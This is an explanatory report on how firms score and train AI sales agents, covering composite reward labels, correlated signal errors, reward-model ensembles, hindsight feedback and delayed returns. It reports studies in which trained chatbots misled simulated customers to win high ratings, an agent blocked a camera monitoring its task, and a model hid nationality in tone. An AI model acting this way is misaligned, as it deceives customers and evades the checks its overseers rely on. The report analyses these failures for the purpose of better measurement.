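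For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, which could be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, which could also be chance.

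The sample is too small to rule out that some participants noticed a little. They were volunteers who worked for the company that ran the experiment, and the agents represented private buyers and sellers, not a shop. Participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, so they had more to compare than most shop customers do, but the items they bought and sold differed between markets, which probably made the price differences harder to spot.

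A higher price may sometimes improve the rating. *Project Deal* had people judge their deals, whereas *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers. In one condition, the seller tried to anchor the negotiation by opening with a high price so that later offers would look low by comparison. The agreed prices were higher than without the anchor, but in 32 of the 50 dialogues selected for close study, the simulated buyer reported more satisfaction. The researchers suggest that bargaining down from a high opening price looked like a success to the buyer, and that the two sides had built a good relationship.

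No people took part, and simulated buyers may not react as people do, but the mechanism is familiar from shops. A customer who pays £300 for a sofa with a fictitious "original price" of £400 may be happier than one who pays £260 for the same sofa with no discount.

Advice that works against the customer can also go unnoticed. In a master's thesis, Voo (2026) gave some negotiators an AI assistant that undermined them. These negotiators were significantly less successful, and those who asked the assistant for advice consistently failed to detect the deception. People may also prefer the less useful kind of help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI assistance. The participants preferred the Advisor, which recommended moves, but gained most with the Delegate, which acted for them. If shoppers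 also prefer assistants that benefit them less, satisfaction surveys could favour the less useful assistant.

### Other gaps that the signals share

The four signals can also miss harm to people who aren't customers, even when the customer has no mistaken beliefs. Suppose an agent recommends a powerful outdoor speaker to someone in a flat with thin walls. He loves it, but it keeps his neighbours awake. They can't return the speaker, and if they complain, it will be to him or the landlord. Customer value doesn't include harm to the neighbours either, so even a perfect measure of it would miss this harm. A firm that cares about third parties has to include harm to them in its goal before it looks for a signal.

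Financial harm can be too gradual to prompt anyone to act. An agent might persuade a customer with ample savings to pay for a £600 sofa over two years at an annual interest rate of 30%. She pays about £180 in interest, or £7.50 a month. She may know this and still not complain, because in any one month £7.50 doesn't seem worth a phone call. The sofa is fine, so she has no reason to return it, and a survey about the sofa won't cover the loan.

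People who give up also produce very little data. A customer who leaves in frustration without buying has nothing to return and is unlikely to answer a survey about the shop, so L is 0 for that conversation.

This can reward the agent for driving some customers away. Suppose customers with poor eyesight struggle with a shop's size charts, return half of what they buy and complain about a quarter of their purchases. With the weights in L, each of their purchases earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 0 points on average, before surveys. If their survey scores are mostly low, the agent scores higher when they leave. It could learn to give short, unhelpful answers to anyone who asks for help with the charts, and the firm would record fewer returns, fewer complaints and higher average ratings.

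### Shared errors in reward models

Language-model developers ran into a similar problem with reward models, which learn from people's judgements to predict which responses they would prefer. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, so that people don't have to read them all. Because its predictions contain errors, the language model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. An obvious remedy is to train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, in the hope that the others won't overrate a response that one of them does.

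Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in reranking, where a language model writes several responses and the reward determines which one is used. They found that optimising for a single reward model did not improve the score from another reward model trained on the same data, so the apparent progress came largely from errors peculiar to one model. Averaging can reduce errors of this kind, and the ensembles did reduce the problem.

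Ensembles helped more when their members had less in common. A reward model usually starts as a general language model trained on a large body of text (pretraining), and is then trained on people's judgements (fine-tuning). A number called a seed controls the randomness in each stage. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds outperformed individual reward models, but those with different pretraining seeds generalised better. This fits the formula for averaged errors, since models that share less of their training presumably have a lower r.

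But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the reward models in an ensemble sometimes made similar errors. They probably did so because they learnt from the same judgements. If the people who made those judgements tended to mistake a confident answer for a correct one, every model would learn the same mistake, and adding models wouldn't correct it.

Later research has tried to get varied reward models with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one large network and differ only in their small output layers. It cites a comparison in which these ensembles were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles that used LoRA, a method that trains small add-on modules inside a network. It also cites a study that emphasises the diversity of the reward signals, and notes that strengthening an individual reward model can leave systematic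 biases in place.

The components of L differ from one another much more than these reward models do. A warehouse scan and a survey answer come from separate systems, so a fault in the scanner won't affect the survey. This is an advantage over an ensemble, but only for errors that arise in the firm's systems. When the customer herself is mistaken, both systems correctly record that she returned nothing and is happy.

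### Signals that bypass the customer's beliefs

Some signals don't depend on what the customer has noticed. Software can compare the price she paid with prices for equivalent products elsewhere. An independent expert can read the conversation and judge whether the product suited the needs she described. For a subscription, usage records may show that she has never logged in.

Price comparisons and expert reviews have errors too. A price comparison might leave out a longer guarantee, and an expert might see no point in an expensive coffee machine that its owner loves. But these errors have little to do with whether the customer has noticed a problem, so they should be only weakly correlated with the errors in returns, complaints and surveys.

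Adding one signal with an unrelated error can improve a composite label more than adding any number of signals with similar errors. If four signals each have error variance s² and the correlation r between any two of their errors is 0.5, the error variance of their average is 0.625 s².

| What the firm adds to the four signals | Variance of the combined error |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.625 s² |
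| A fifth signal of the same kind | 0.6 s² |
| An unlimited number of signals of the same kind | 0.5 s² |
| One signal with an unrelated error of equal size, in a simple average | 0.44 s² |
| The same unrelated signal, with the best weight | 0.385 s² |

The best weight for the unrelated signal is about 38%, and the original four share the rest. These figures are for measurement only and don't account for an optimiser exploiting errors in the new signal.

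The firm also has to make sure that the new signal is independent. An expert who reads only the transcript gets her information about the products from the agent. If the agent falsely says that no cheaper contract exists, she needs the catalogue to catch the error. The firm's own price list won't show her that a rival charges half as much.

An AI auditor costs less than a human expert but may be misled by the same tactics as the customer. The simulated buyers that reported more satisfaction after a high opening price were language models, and an auditor built on a similar model might also rate the deal more favorably because of the discount. The choice of model can matter. In 35 of the 50 cases in that experiment, a buyer built on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, agreed to a lower price than one built on GPT-4o.

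Auditors can't replace customers, because only the customer knows whether she likes the colour of her sofa. Another approach is to correct a customer's beliefs before asking for her opinion, for instance by showing her what other people paid.

### Measuring the correlation before training

A firm can estimate r from old conversations, but the correlation between the signals themselves isn't enough, because good signals also agree with each other when they all reflect customer value. If customer value and the errors have equal variance, two signals have a correlation of 0.5 when their errors are unrelated and 0.75 when their errors have an r of 0.5. A firm that finds a correlation of 0.6 can't tell how much of it comes from accuracy and how much from shared errors.

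To separate them, the firm needs an outside estimate of customer value. It could ask experts to review a random sample of a few hundred conversations and estimate, in pounds, how much better or worse off each customer was. It would then convert each signal to the same scale, subtract the expert's estimate, and check whether the differences are correlated across signals.

Experts' errors make the signals' errors seem more correlated than they are. If an expert overestimates what a customer gained, every signal for that conversation looks too low. If the signals' errors were actually unrelated and the expert's error had a quarter of the variance of each signal's error, the calculation would give an r of 0.2 instead of 0. The firm can avoid this by having two experts work separately, then subtracting one expert's estimate from the first signal and the other's from the second. The experts' errors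 then don't add to the covariance, as long as they are unrelated to each other.

Rare tactics may not appear in the sample. If the agent hides a cheaper option in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example.

### Why the correlation may not survive training

Any such estimate describes how the old agent behaved. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies this limitation mathematically, but for the correlation between a proxy and the true reward, not between the errors of several signals. It builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which measures that correlation over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, such as the old agent. In situations the old agent never reaches, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount without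 affecting the measured correlation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when an optimiser changes the policy. Applied to a sales agent, with each conversation treated as a single step, it says

change in customer value ≥ c × g − √(1 − c²) × √(D − g²)

Here c is the correlation between the label and customer value under the old agent, and g is how much the label has risen. Changes in both the label and customer value are measured in standard deviations under the old agent. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new agent's behaviour differs from the old agent's. It grows especially fast when something rare becomes common.

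Suppose c is 0.8, a high correlation for a label of this kind, and training raises the label by 0.3 standard deviations. If the agent did this by using one tactic in 20% of conversations instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged, D is about 0.11 and customer value must have risen by at least 0.15 standard deviations. If the tactic went from 1% of conversations to 20%, D is about 3.6 and the lower bound on the change in customer value is −0.89 standard deviations, so the same rise in the label is compatible with a large loss for customers.

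The bound is the worst case that the measured correlation allows, and the actual outcome may be much better. But the theorem gives no guarantee for a tactic that the old agent never used. The firm would have to send its experts a sample of the new agent's conversations, including many with the highest labels, because a large shared error is one way for a conversation to get a high label.

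## What changes when customers judge after the outcome

Customers correct some of their mistaken beliefs by using what they bought. A woman who thinks her new television has 8K resolution may learn on the first evening that it doesn't. If the firm scores the conversation after that evening, a false claim about the resolution should lower the agent's score. This is the main argument for a long observation window.

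The argument depends on when the customer gives her rating. Foresight feedback is a rating based on what she expects to happen, and hindsight feedback is a rating she gives once she knows the result. If she rates the chat before the television arrives, she is rating a prediction based mostly on information from the agent. The agent can raise that rating by finding her a better television or by making her expect more of the same one. Raising her expectations is usually easier, since it may take only one false sentence, and she notices only after she has submitted her rating.

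L mixes foresight and hindsight feedback. A purchase works like foresight feedback, because the customer pays before she knows what she is getting. Returns and complaints are mostly hindsight feedback, and a survey can be either, depending on when the firm sends it. A longer window gives customers more time to return things and complain, but it doesn't change a survey they answered on the first day.

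### A simulated shop

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on both kinds of feedback. In each simulated conversation, a customer considered three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. Every product had a price and eight features, and its description could present each feature favourably, unfavourably or not at all. The chatbot saw the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them. She needed one specific feature, and in some scenarios she also wanted the lowest price.

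The researchers scored each customer on what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. If the product has the feature, her score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product costs $800 scores 0.8.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to chatbots from two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. With immediate feedback, it compared the service without knowing how the purchase turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. With full hindsight, it first received all the outcome information.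 The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,200 other examples.

Liang and colleagues used two training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a reward model on the comparisons, then reinforces new replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot towards the preferred conversations without a reward model. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

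| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, which was worse than buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot trained with immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the product description didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did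 have 8K.

When customers judged after the outcome, true utility became positive, but only modestly higher than the 0 a customer gets by never buying. Some scenarios had no suitable product, which limited how high the average could go. Liang and colleagues found the same general pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

### Tests with people

The researchers also recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the feature or the price, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and then rated the service. Buyers then learnt whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or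 return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so the firm could not have identified the misleading chatbot from a survey sent straight after the chat. The second ratings differ by more than a point.

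Buyers in *RLHS* learnt the result between their two ratings, but very little time passed, since the whole session took a median of about five minutes. The benefit therefore came from what buyers learnt, although an early abstract credits it to "simply delaying human feedback". Waiting helps a firm only if customers learn something in the meantime, and a firm that told them the relevant fact on the day of delivery might get most of the benefit without a long wait.

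We can calculate L from the study's figures if we assume that everyone buys and answers the survey, everyone who regrets the purchase returns it, and nobody complains. If the survey follows the chat and the window closes before any returns, the misleading chatbot earns 1.19 points per sale and the other earns 1.17. If the label uses the later survey and includes returns, the misleading chatbot earns 0.27 and the other earns 0.95, so the misleading chatbot would need about three and a half times as many sales to match the other's total.

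Real customers are less thorough. If only half of those with regrets return the product and nobody answers the later survey, the figures are 0.68 and 0.89, and the misleading chatbot needs only about 30% more sales to match the honest one. Honesty would still have an advantage under L, but a persuasive agent might overcome it.

### The theory and its assumptions

Liang and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a conversation leaves the customer with certain beliefs. These beliefs affect her utility because they determine which product she buys. In foresight feedback they have a second effect, because she also uses them to predict how good that product will be:

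foresight value = expected utility if the world is as the customer believes

hindsight value = expected utility if the world is as a separate model predicts

The separate model, called a world model, predicts what happens after the purchase without seeing the conversation. It can be wrong about a television, but the chatbot can't make its predictions worse by lying to the customer. The researchers tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small model they were training. With PPO, the chatbot still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger world model.

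They also prove that a longer horizon brings the measured difference between two agents closer to the true one. Suppose a customer's gain or loss in any month lies between two fixed limits, and each month counts γ times as much as the month before. After m months, the error in the measured difference is at most

γᵐ × (upper limit − lower limit) ÷ (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, a two-month window leaves up to 81% of the largest possible difference unmeasured, compared with up to 28% for a one-year window and up to 8% for a two-year window. These are worst cases. A buyer learns most of what matters about headphones within a week, but even a two-year window would miss nearly all the benefits of a pension because they arrive so late.

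The first version of the paper states two assumptions behind this. The agent's output must not affect how the world responds to the customer's actions, and the customer must accurately judge the benefits she has received so far. A simulation can guarantee the first by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt. But real customers remember what the agent told them, so a shop can't guarantee that they will judge accurately. For example, a customer who was told that all good fridges hum may not realise that hers is faulty, even after a month.

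### What partial hindsight leaves out

With partial hindsight, the customer learns about the product she chose but not about those she turned down. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, she needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks and prefers the cheapest. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells her that only the $950 model meets her requirement, and she buys it. She then finds that the racks are adjustable, so she has no reason to lower her rating. But she has paid $180 too much, and her true utility is 0.81 instead of 1.

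Most real hindsight is partial, because shops rarely tell customers about the better deal they missed. Full hindsight did slightly better than partial hindsight in the experiments, with a true utility of 0.24 instead of 0.18 under PPO. However long the firm waits for feedback, it won't learn about harms that customers never discover.

The experiments were easier than shopping in other ways. Each customer had one clear requirement, and the researchers told every buyer whether the product met it. Someone who buys a mattress has to work out for herself whether it is causing her backache. Participants in the human study also weren't spending their own money, so returning a product cost them nothing.

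The training feedback came from a language model, although a separate test gives some reason to trust it. The researchers had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. Its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, and agreement is probably easier about a missing feature than about a sofa's comfort.

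### When the agent gets another turn

A longer window can also give the agent more to exploit. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish reward hacks that need one action from those that need several. Hindsight feedback is aimed at one-action hacks, such as a lie in a single chat. They worry that training on outcomes can teach an agent strategies in which one action prepares for another.

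One of their experiments uses a small grid, where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in. Agents that optimised over long horizons learnt to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent that optimised only its next move, guided by estimates of how useful each move was, did not learn to do this.

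In another experiment, more directly relevant to *RLHS*, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and a second, unchanging model decided each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality improved the score. The first model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary when its text was judged by the final decision, even when it optimised only its own step. In the simulated shop in *RLHS*, by contrast, a false claim could change what the customer bought but not the table of features that determined her utility. Hindsight seems to protect a label only to the extent that the agent can't influence the final check and the check measures what the firm wants.

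Farquhar and colleagues would rather have an overseer judge whether each action seems sensible, without seeing its results. They acknowledge that this can't prevent one-step hacks such as flattery, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. Their argument is about future agents whose plans people can't follow.

How long the firm waits before scoring a sales agent's conversation matters, and so does how many of the agent's later actions count towards the same score. In the simulated shop, the agent did nothing after the sale. An agent that also answers support messages during a 60-day window could learn to overpromise before the sale and placate the customer afterwards. A separate support system would make this harder, but the loan experiment suggests that an agent can learn to exploit a second system that never changes.

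### The costs of waiting

With 1,000 conversations a day and a 60-day window, a firm always has about 60,000 conversations that it can't score yet. If it waits for each batch's scores before training the next version, it completes about six rounds a year, compared with 52 with a one-week window. A tactic that harms customers can run for two months before the scores reflect it.

The later an outcome is measured, the more things besides the conversation affect it. Suppose a new version of the agent changes each customer's total spending by £5, and monthly spending otherwise varies with a standard deviation of £40, independently from month to month. By the rule of thumb used earlier for A/B tests, the firm needs about 1,000 customers per version if it measures spending over one month and about 12,300 if it measures over twelve. The longer window is statistically worthwhile only if the agent's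 effect grows to at least £17 over the year, because random variation in total spending grows with the square root of the number of months.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google met this problem when they tried to make a recommender system bring users back more often. They describe such long-term outcomes as much harder to optimise because the events are sparse and the signal is weak compared with noise. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, they looked for early behaviour that predicted how much more often people would visit over five months, then used that behaviour as a reward.

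Waiting also makes it harder to tell which part of a conversation caused the result. A customer might chat with the agent three times, buy after the second chat and complain after the third. The firm has to decide which chats led to the complaint. Even within one chat, a single score for 20 messages doesn't show which message misled the customer. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) addresses the problem within a single dialogue. A language model comments on each turn, estimates the user's mood and the chance of success, and then combines the comments into feedback on the whole dialogue.

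These methods save time by going back to predicting the outcome. *DMRL* (2026), on advertising, uses a prediction similar to the surrogate index but adds information about the change being made. As with the surrogate index, an agent trained on this prediction may learn to raise it without improving the outcome. A firm can at least keep the agent's claims out of the prediction by basing it on the order and the customer's history instead of the conversation.

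## Returns and complaints that arrive after the label closes

If a shop scores each conversation after 30 days, the label counts only what has happened by then. If a customer returns her coat on day 34, her label still shows a sale with no return. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ended before an event happened, so the record can't show whether it happened later. The label therefore gives the same score to a customer who returns an item after day 30 as to one who never returns it.

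Label maturity is the share of all events that will eventually arrive that have arrived by a given age. If 100 of 1,000 buyers will return a product and 60 have done so by day 30, the labels are then 60% mature for returns. The components mature at different speeds. The table shows some typical deadlines for a customer who orders online and gets her parcel five days later.

| Event | Usual deadline | Latest day after the order |
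| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | None, since payment comes with the order | 0 |
| Change of mind, under EU and UK law | 14 days from delivery to cancel, then 14 more to send the goods back | 33 |
| Card dispute over missing or faulty goods, under Visa and Mastercard rules | Usually 120 days from actual or expected delivery | About 125 |
| Non-renewal of an annual subscription | The end of the term | 365 |
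| Claim for faulty goods, under the EU legal guarantee | Two years from delivery | About 735 |

A label calculated soon after a sale is therefore too favourable, because it includes the full credit for the sale but only some of the deductions. If a customer posts her coat back on day 33, she has met the legal deadline, but a 30-day window misses the return. A 60-day window would include it but still miss many card disputes and every non-renewal. A one-year window would include most of these, but long windows slow learning and add noise.

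### When the worse agent looks better

If every label were too favourable by the same amount, the firm could still tell which agent was better. The trouble starts when two agents' returns arrive at different speeds. For a window of H days,

observed return rate = eventual return rate × share of returns that arrive within H days

Suppose a label counts only returns that arrive within 30 days. Customers eventually return 12% of what agent A sells, and 75% of those returns arrive within 30 days, so the firm sees a return rate of 9%. Customers eventually return 16% of what agent B sells, but only half of those returns arrive within 30 days, so the firm sees 8%. B's observed return rate is one percentage point lower than A's, although its eventual rate is four points higher.

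B's returns are 1.33 times as common as A's, but A's are 1.5 times as likely to arrive before the label closes. The recorded return rates are therefore 9% for A and 8% for B, which reverses the true order. More data would only make the firm more confident in the wrong answer. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, about 12,000 sales per agent are enough to detect this one-point gap.

The next table extends the example to other windows. It assumes that half of A's outstanding returns arrive every 15 days and half of B's every 30 days, which matches the figures above.

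| Window | Returns seen for A | Returns seen for B | Agent that looks better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 3.3% | 2.4% | B |
| 14 days | 5.7% | 4.4% | B |
| 30 days | 9.0% | 8.0% | B |
| 60 days | 11.3% | 12.0% | A |
| 90 days | 11.8% | 14.0% | A |
| No limit | 12.0% | 16.0% | A |

The ranking of the two agents becomes correct after about 48 days. At 60 days the firm would choose the right agent but would think the two were almost equally good.

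B's returns could be slower for innocent reasons. It may sell more gifts, which stay wrapped until a birthday, or more appliances that fail after a few weeks. An agent can also cause the delay, for instance by asking an unhappy buyer to give the product another month.

A firm can misjudge two agents by comparing sales of different ages, even when the agents' returns arrive equally fast. Suppose an old agent and a new one both have A's return pattern. The old agent's sales are all at least 90 days old, while the new agent started 30 days ago and has sold at a steady rate since. Counting returns to date gives nearly 12% for the old agent and 5.5% for the new one, so the new agent seems to have halved the return rate. Comparing sales at the same age removes this error, but it doesn't prevent the reversal between A and B.

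### Estimating the returns still to come

Online advertisers were working on this problem before anyone trained sales agents. They want to know which ad clicks lead to a purchase, called a conversion, and *Display advertising* (2017) puts the delay between the two at anything from a few milliseconds to months. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that 60% of the conversions that arrived within 30 days came within one day, 80% within seven and 90% within 14. Late returns pose the same statistical problem, although they are bad news for the shop, whereas late conversions are good news for the advertiser.

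Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, used two models together. One estimates the probability p that a conversion ever happens, and the other estimates how long it takes. For returns, let s be the share of eventual returns still outstanding at a sale's current age. A sale can have no return so far for two reasons, so

probability of no return so far = (1 − p) + p × s

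The first term covers customers who will never return the product, and the second covers those who will but haven't yet. Dividing the second term by the total gives the probability that a silent customer will still return it:

probability of a later return = p × s ÷ (1 − p + p × s)

For agent B, p is 0.16 and s is 0.5 after 30 days. A customer who hasn't returned her purchase by then has an 8.7% chance of returning it later. After 90 days, s is 0.125 and the chance falls to 2.3%. The firm could therefore deduct 0.087 points for an unreturned purchase at 30 days, whereas L deducts nothing.

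Both p and s can vary with the customer and the product. Training picks the values that make the whole record most probable, including the cases where no event has been recorded yet. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, so a fixed fraction of the outstanding events arrives each day, as in the example of A and B.

Real delays can be less regular than an exponential model assumes. Suppose 10% of buyers return a blender because they dislike it, half of them within a week, and another 6% return it when a part breaks after about 100 days. By day 30, about 95% of the first group have returned theirs and none of the second group have. A model with exponential delays would estimate that about 10% of buyers return the blender and that nearly all the returns are in. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and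 colleagues, 2021) describes delays in Google's advertising work as long-tailed, different for each advertiser, liable to change over time and often unlike any standard distribution. More flexible delay models exist, but none can estimate the returns for breakage from data collected before any blender has broken.

### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting suits systems that keep learning as data come in. The system first waits a short time and records every sale without a return as "no return". If a return arrives later, the system adds a second record of the same sale, marked as a return. It then weights the records to cancel the distortion that the duplicates cause. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, developed a version of this for advertising. If d is the share of returns that arrive late, the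 weights are

return: 1 + p × d

no return: (1 − p) × (1 + p × d) ÷ (1 − p + p × d)

Suppose agent B makes 1,000 sales. After 30 days the system has recorded 80 returns and 920 sales without one. Another 80 returns arrive later and are added as new records, so 160 of the 1,080 records, or 14.8%, are returns. Weighting each return by 1.08 and each non-return by about 0.986 raises that share to 16%, which matches the true rate of 160 returns from 1,000 sales.

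The weights cancel the effect of the duplicates but can't account for returns that haven't arrived. In a new agent's first month, when the system has only the first 80 returns, the same weights give an estimate of 8.7%.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights adjust for sales of different ages. Each recorded event counts as one divided by the probability that the firm was still tracking the sale when the event happened. Suppose the firm wants to estimate the 90-day return rate for B's 1,000 sales, of which half are 90 days old and half are 30 days old.

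- In the first 30 days after a sale, customers return 80 products. The firm has watched all 1,000 sales for that long, so each return counts once.
- Between day 30 and day 90, customers return another 30 products. The firm could have seen these returns only in the older half, so each counts twice.

The total is 80 + 60 = 140 returns, or 14%, which matches the 90-day rate for B in the earlier table. Counting each return once would give 11%. If only one sale in 20 were old enough, each late return would count 20 times, and a few chance returns could change the estimate a lot.

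Survival models reach the same answer by estimating the risk of return in each period among sales that customers haven't yet returned. In the first 30 days, customers return 8% of B's products, leaving 92%. Of the 460 older sales still unreturned at day 30, customers return 30 by day 90, or about 6.5%. The share still unreturned at day 90 is therefore 0.92 × 0.935 = 0.86, so 14% have come back. A firm can use these risks to see when returns usually come, and can let them vary by product, season and customer. If the oldest sale is 90 days old, neither this method nor censoring weights can estimate a return rate at 180 days unless the firm assumes a shape for the return curve after day 90.

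Waiting is still a strong alternative to these corrections. Li, Pan and colleagues found that waiting a well-chosen time before using each label worked well on all three of their advertising datasets. Of the methods they tested, only their own did better than the best waiting time. Their method trains separate predictors for conversions within several periods, such as one, seven and 30 days, and trains each one only on clicks for which its period has ended. It then learns from older data how to combine the predictors.

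A label can include most of the events and still predict the final outcome poorly. On the Criteo data, 60% of conversions arrive within a day, but the one-day predictor came closest to a model trained on complete labels in only 9% of cases, compared with 25% for the 30-day predictor.

### Refunds that follow purchases

A refund comes after two delays, one before the customer buys and another before she asks for her money back. In *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2023) built a system for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba to predict purchases that customers keep. They used 11 days of click records, with 560 million samples, 3.75 million purchases and 610,000 refunds, so customers got refunds for about 16% of purchases. Customers had three days from the click to buy and three days from the purchase to get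 a refund, so the final label for a click on day 1 was ready only at the end of day 5.

The system, called ECAD, also predicts intermediate events, such as whether a customer will buy within a shorter period, so that it can use more recent clicks. A click from yesterday can train these predictions before its final label is known. ECAD also trains its refund prediction on all clicks, because purchases alone provide too few examples.

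Given one click that led to a kept purchase and one that didn't, ECAD put them in the right order 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a model that waited for the final labels and 86.3% for one that had every label immediately. Zhao and colleagues say the industry treats a difference of 0.1 points as significant. In a seven-day live test, ECAD raised the rate of kept purchases by 5.21% compared with the model that waited.

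Refunds were much harder to predict than purchases. ECAD ranked a refunded purchase above a kept one 68.0% of the time, and immediate access to every label raised this only to 68.5%. So the delay in receiving labels caused little of the difficulty, and most of the reasons for a refund weren't in the data.

Luo and colleagues released their 25 days of Taobao records as a public benchmark called CASCADE. Their method, TESLA, updates about every 15 minutes. It has separate predictors for purchases and refunds, which share part of their network. TESLA applies importance weights to each delay in turn. It also gives quick purchases more influence when it learns to rank clicks, because customers with high purchase rates tend to buy sooner.

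The table shows how often each method ranked a click that led to a kept purchase above one that didn't. The last column sets the model without updates at 0% and the model with immediate labels at 100%.

| Method | Correct order | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates after initial training | 73.5% | 0% |
| Daily updates, using only complete labels | 74.8% | 42% |
| Best earlier correction for delay | 75.5% | 69% |
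| TESLA | 75.9% | 81% |
| Immediate access to complete labels | 76.4% | 100% |

The refund weights contributed little to TESLA's advantage. When Luo and colleagues added them to a simpler version that already had a short refund window, the share in the correct order rose from 75.53% to 75.55%. Sharing part of the network between the two predictors and improving the ranking step both helped more.

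These results are good evidence that a system can use fresh data without counting every purchase that is refunded late as kept, but they cover much shorter delays than a sales agent's label would. The main TESLA experiments counted refunds only up to three days after purchase, and a further test extended this to seven, so many customers wouldn't have had time to use the product.

Advertising systems also have more reason to label outcomes quickly. Luo and colleagues found that purchase rates on Taobao change from hour to hour and drop sharply late at night, so a model that updates once a day is often out of date. A firm that retrains its sales agent every month gains little from having a label within 15 minutes. It can wait for most returns to arrive and correct only for those still to come.

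### The delay has to stay the same

All these corrections rely on estimates of how long events take, which come from past data. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier methods as assuming a stable pattern of delays. TESLA takes its delay probabilities from a model trained on historical records. A lighter version of ECAD also assumes that, among purchases that end in a refund, the time from purchase to refund is independent of the time to purchase. It performed almost as well as the full version, so the assumption did little harm on Alibaba's data.

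The corrections also assume that censoring is uninformative given the features. Among customers who look alike in the data, those the firm has stopped observing must be as likely to return a product or complain later as those it still observes. This is plausible when observation stops only because the data run no later than today, but less so when customers delete their accounts, since unhappy customers may be more likely to do so. If they are, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them, a model will predict the same complaint rate for them as for similar customers who stay, and so underestimate complaints.

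Correcting for late returns with an old agent's delay curve can fail when a new agent's returns arrive more slowly. Suppose a firm knows that 75% of agent A's returns arrive within 30 days. It launches agent B, sees a return rate of 8% after 30 days and divides by 0.75 to estimate an eventual rate of 10.7%. The same calculation gives 12% for A, so the firm prefers B. But only half of B's returns arrive within 30 days, so its true rate is 16%. Dividing both agents' rates by the same number never changes their order, so a shared delay curve can't correct a ranking that is wrong because their delays differ.

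The firm can't fit a separate delay curve for agent B yet, because B has no old sales to fit it to. Product and customer features help if B's returns are slower because it sells more gifts, since the model may have learned from A's records that gifts come back late. They don't help if B describes the same blender more persuasively and buyers spend a month assuming they are using it wrong before they decide it is faulty, because the features would be the same under both agents but the delay would differ.

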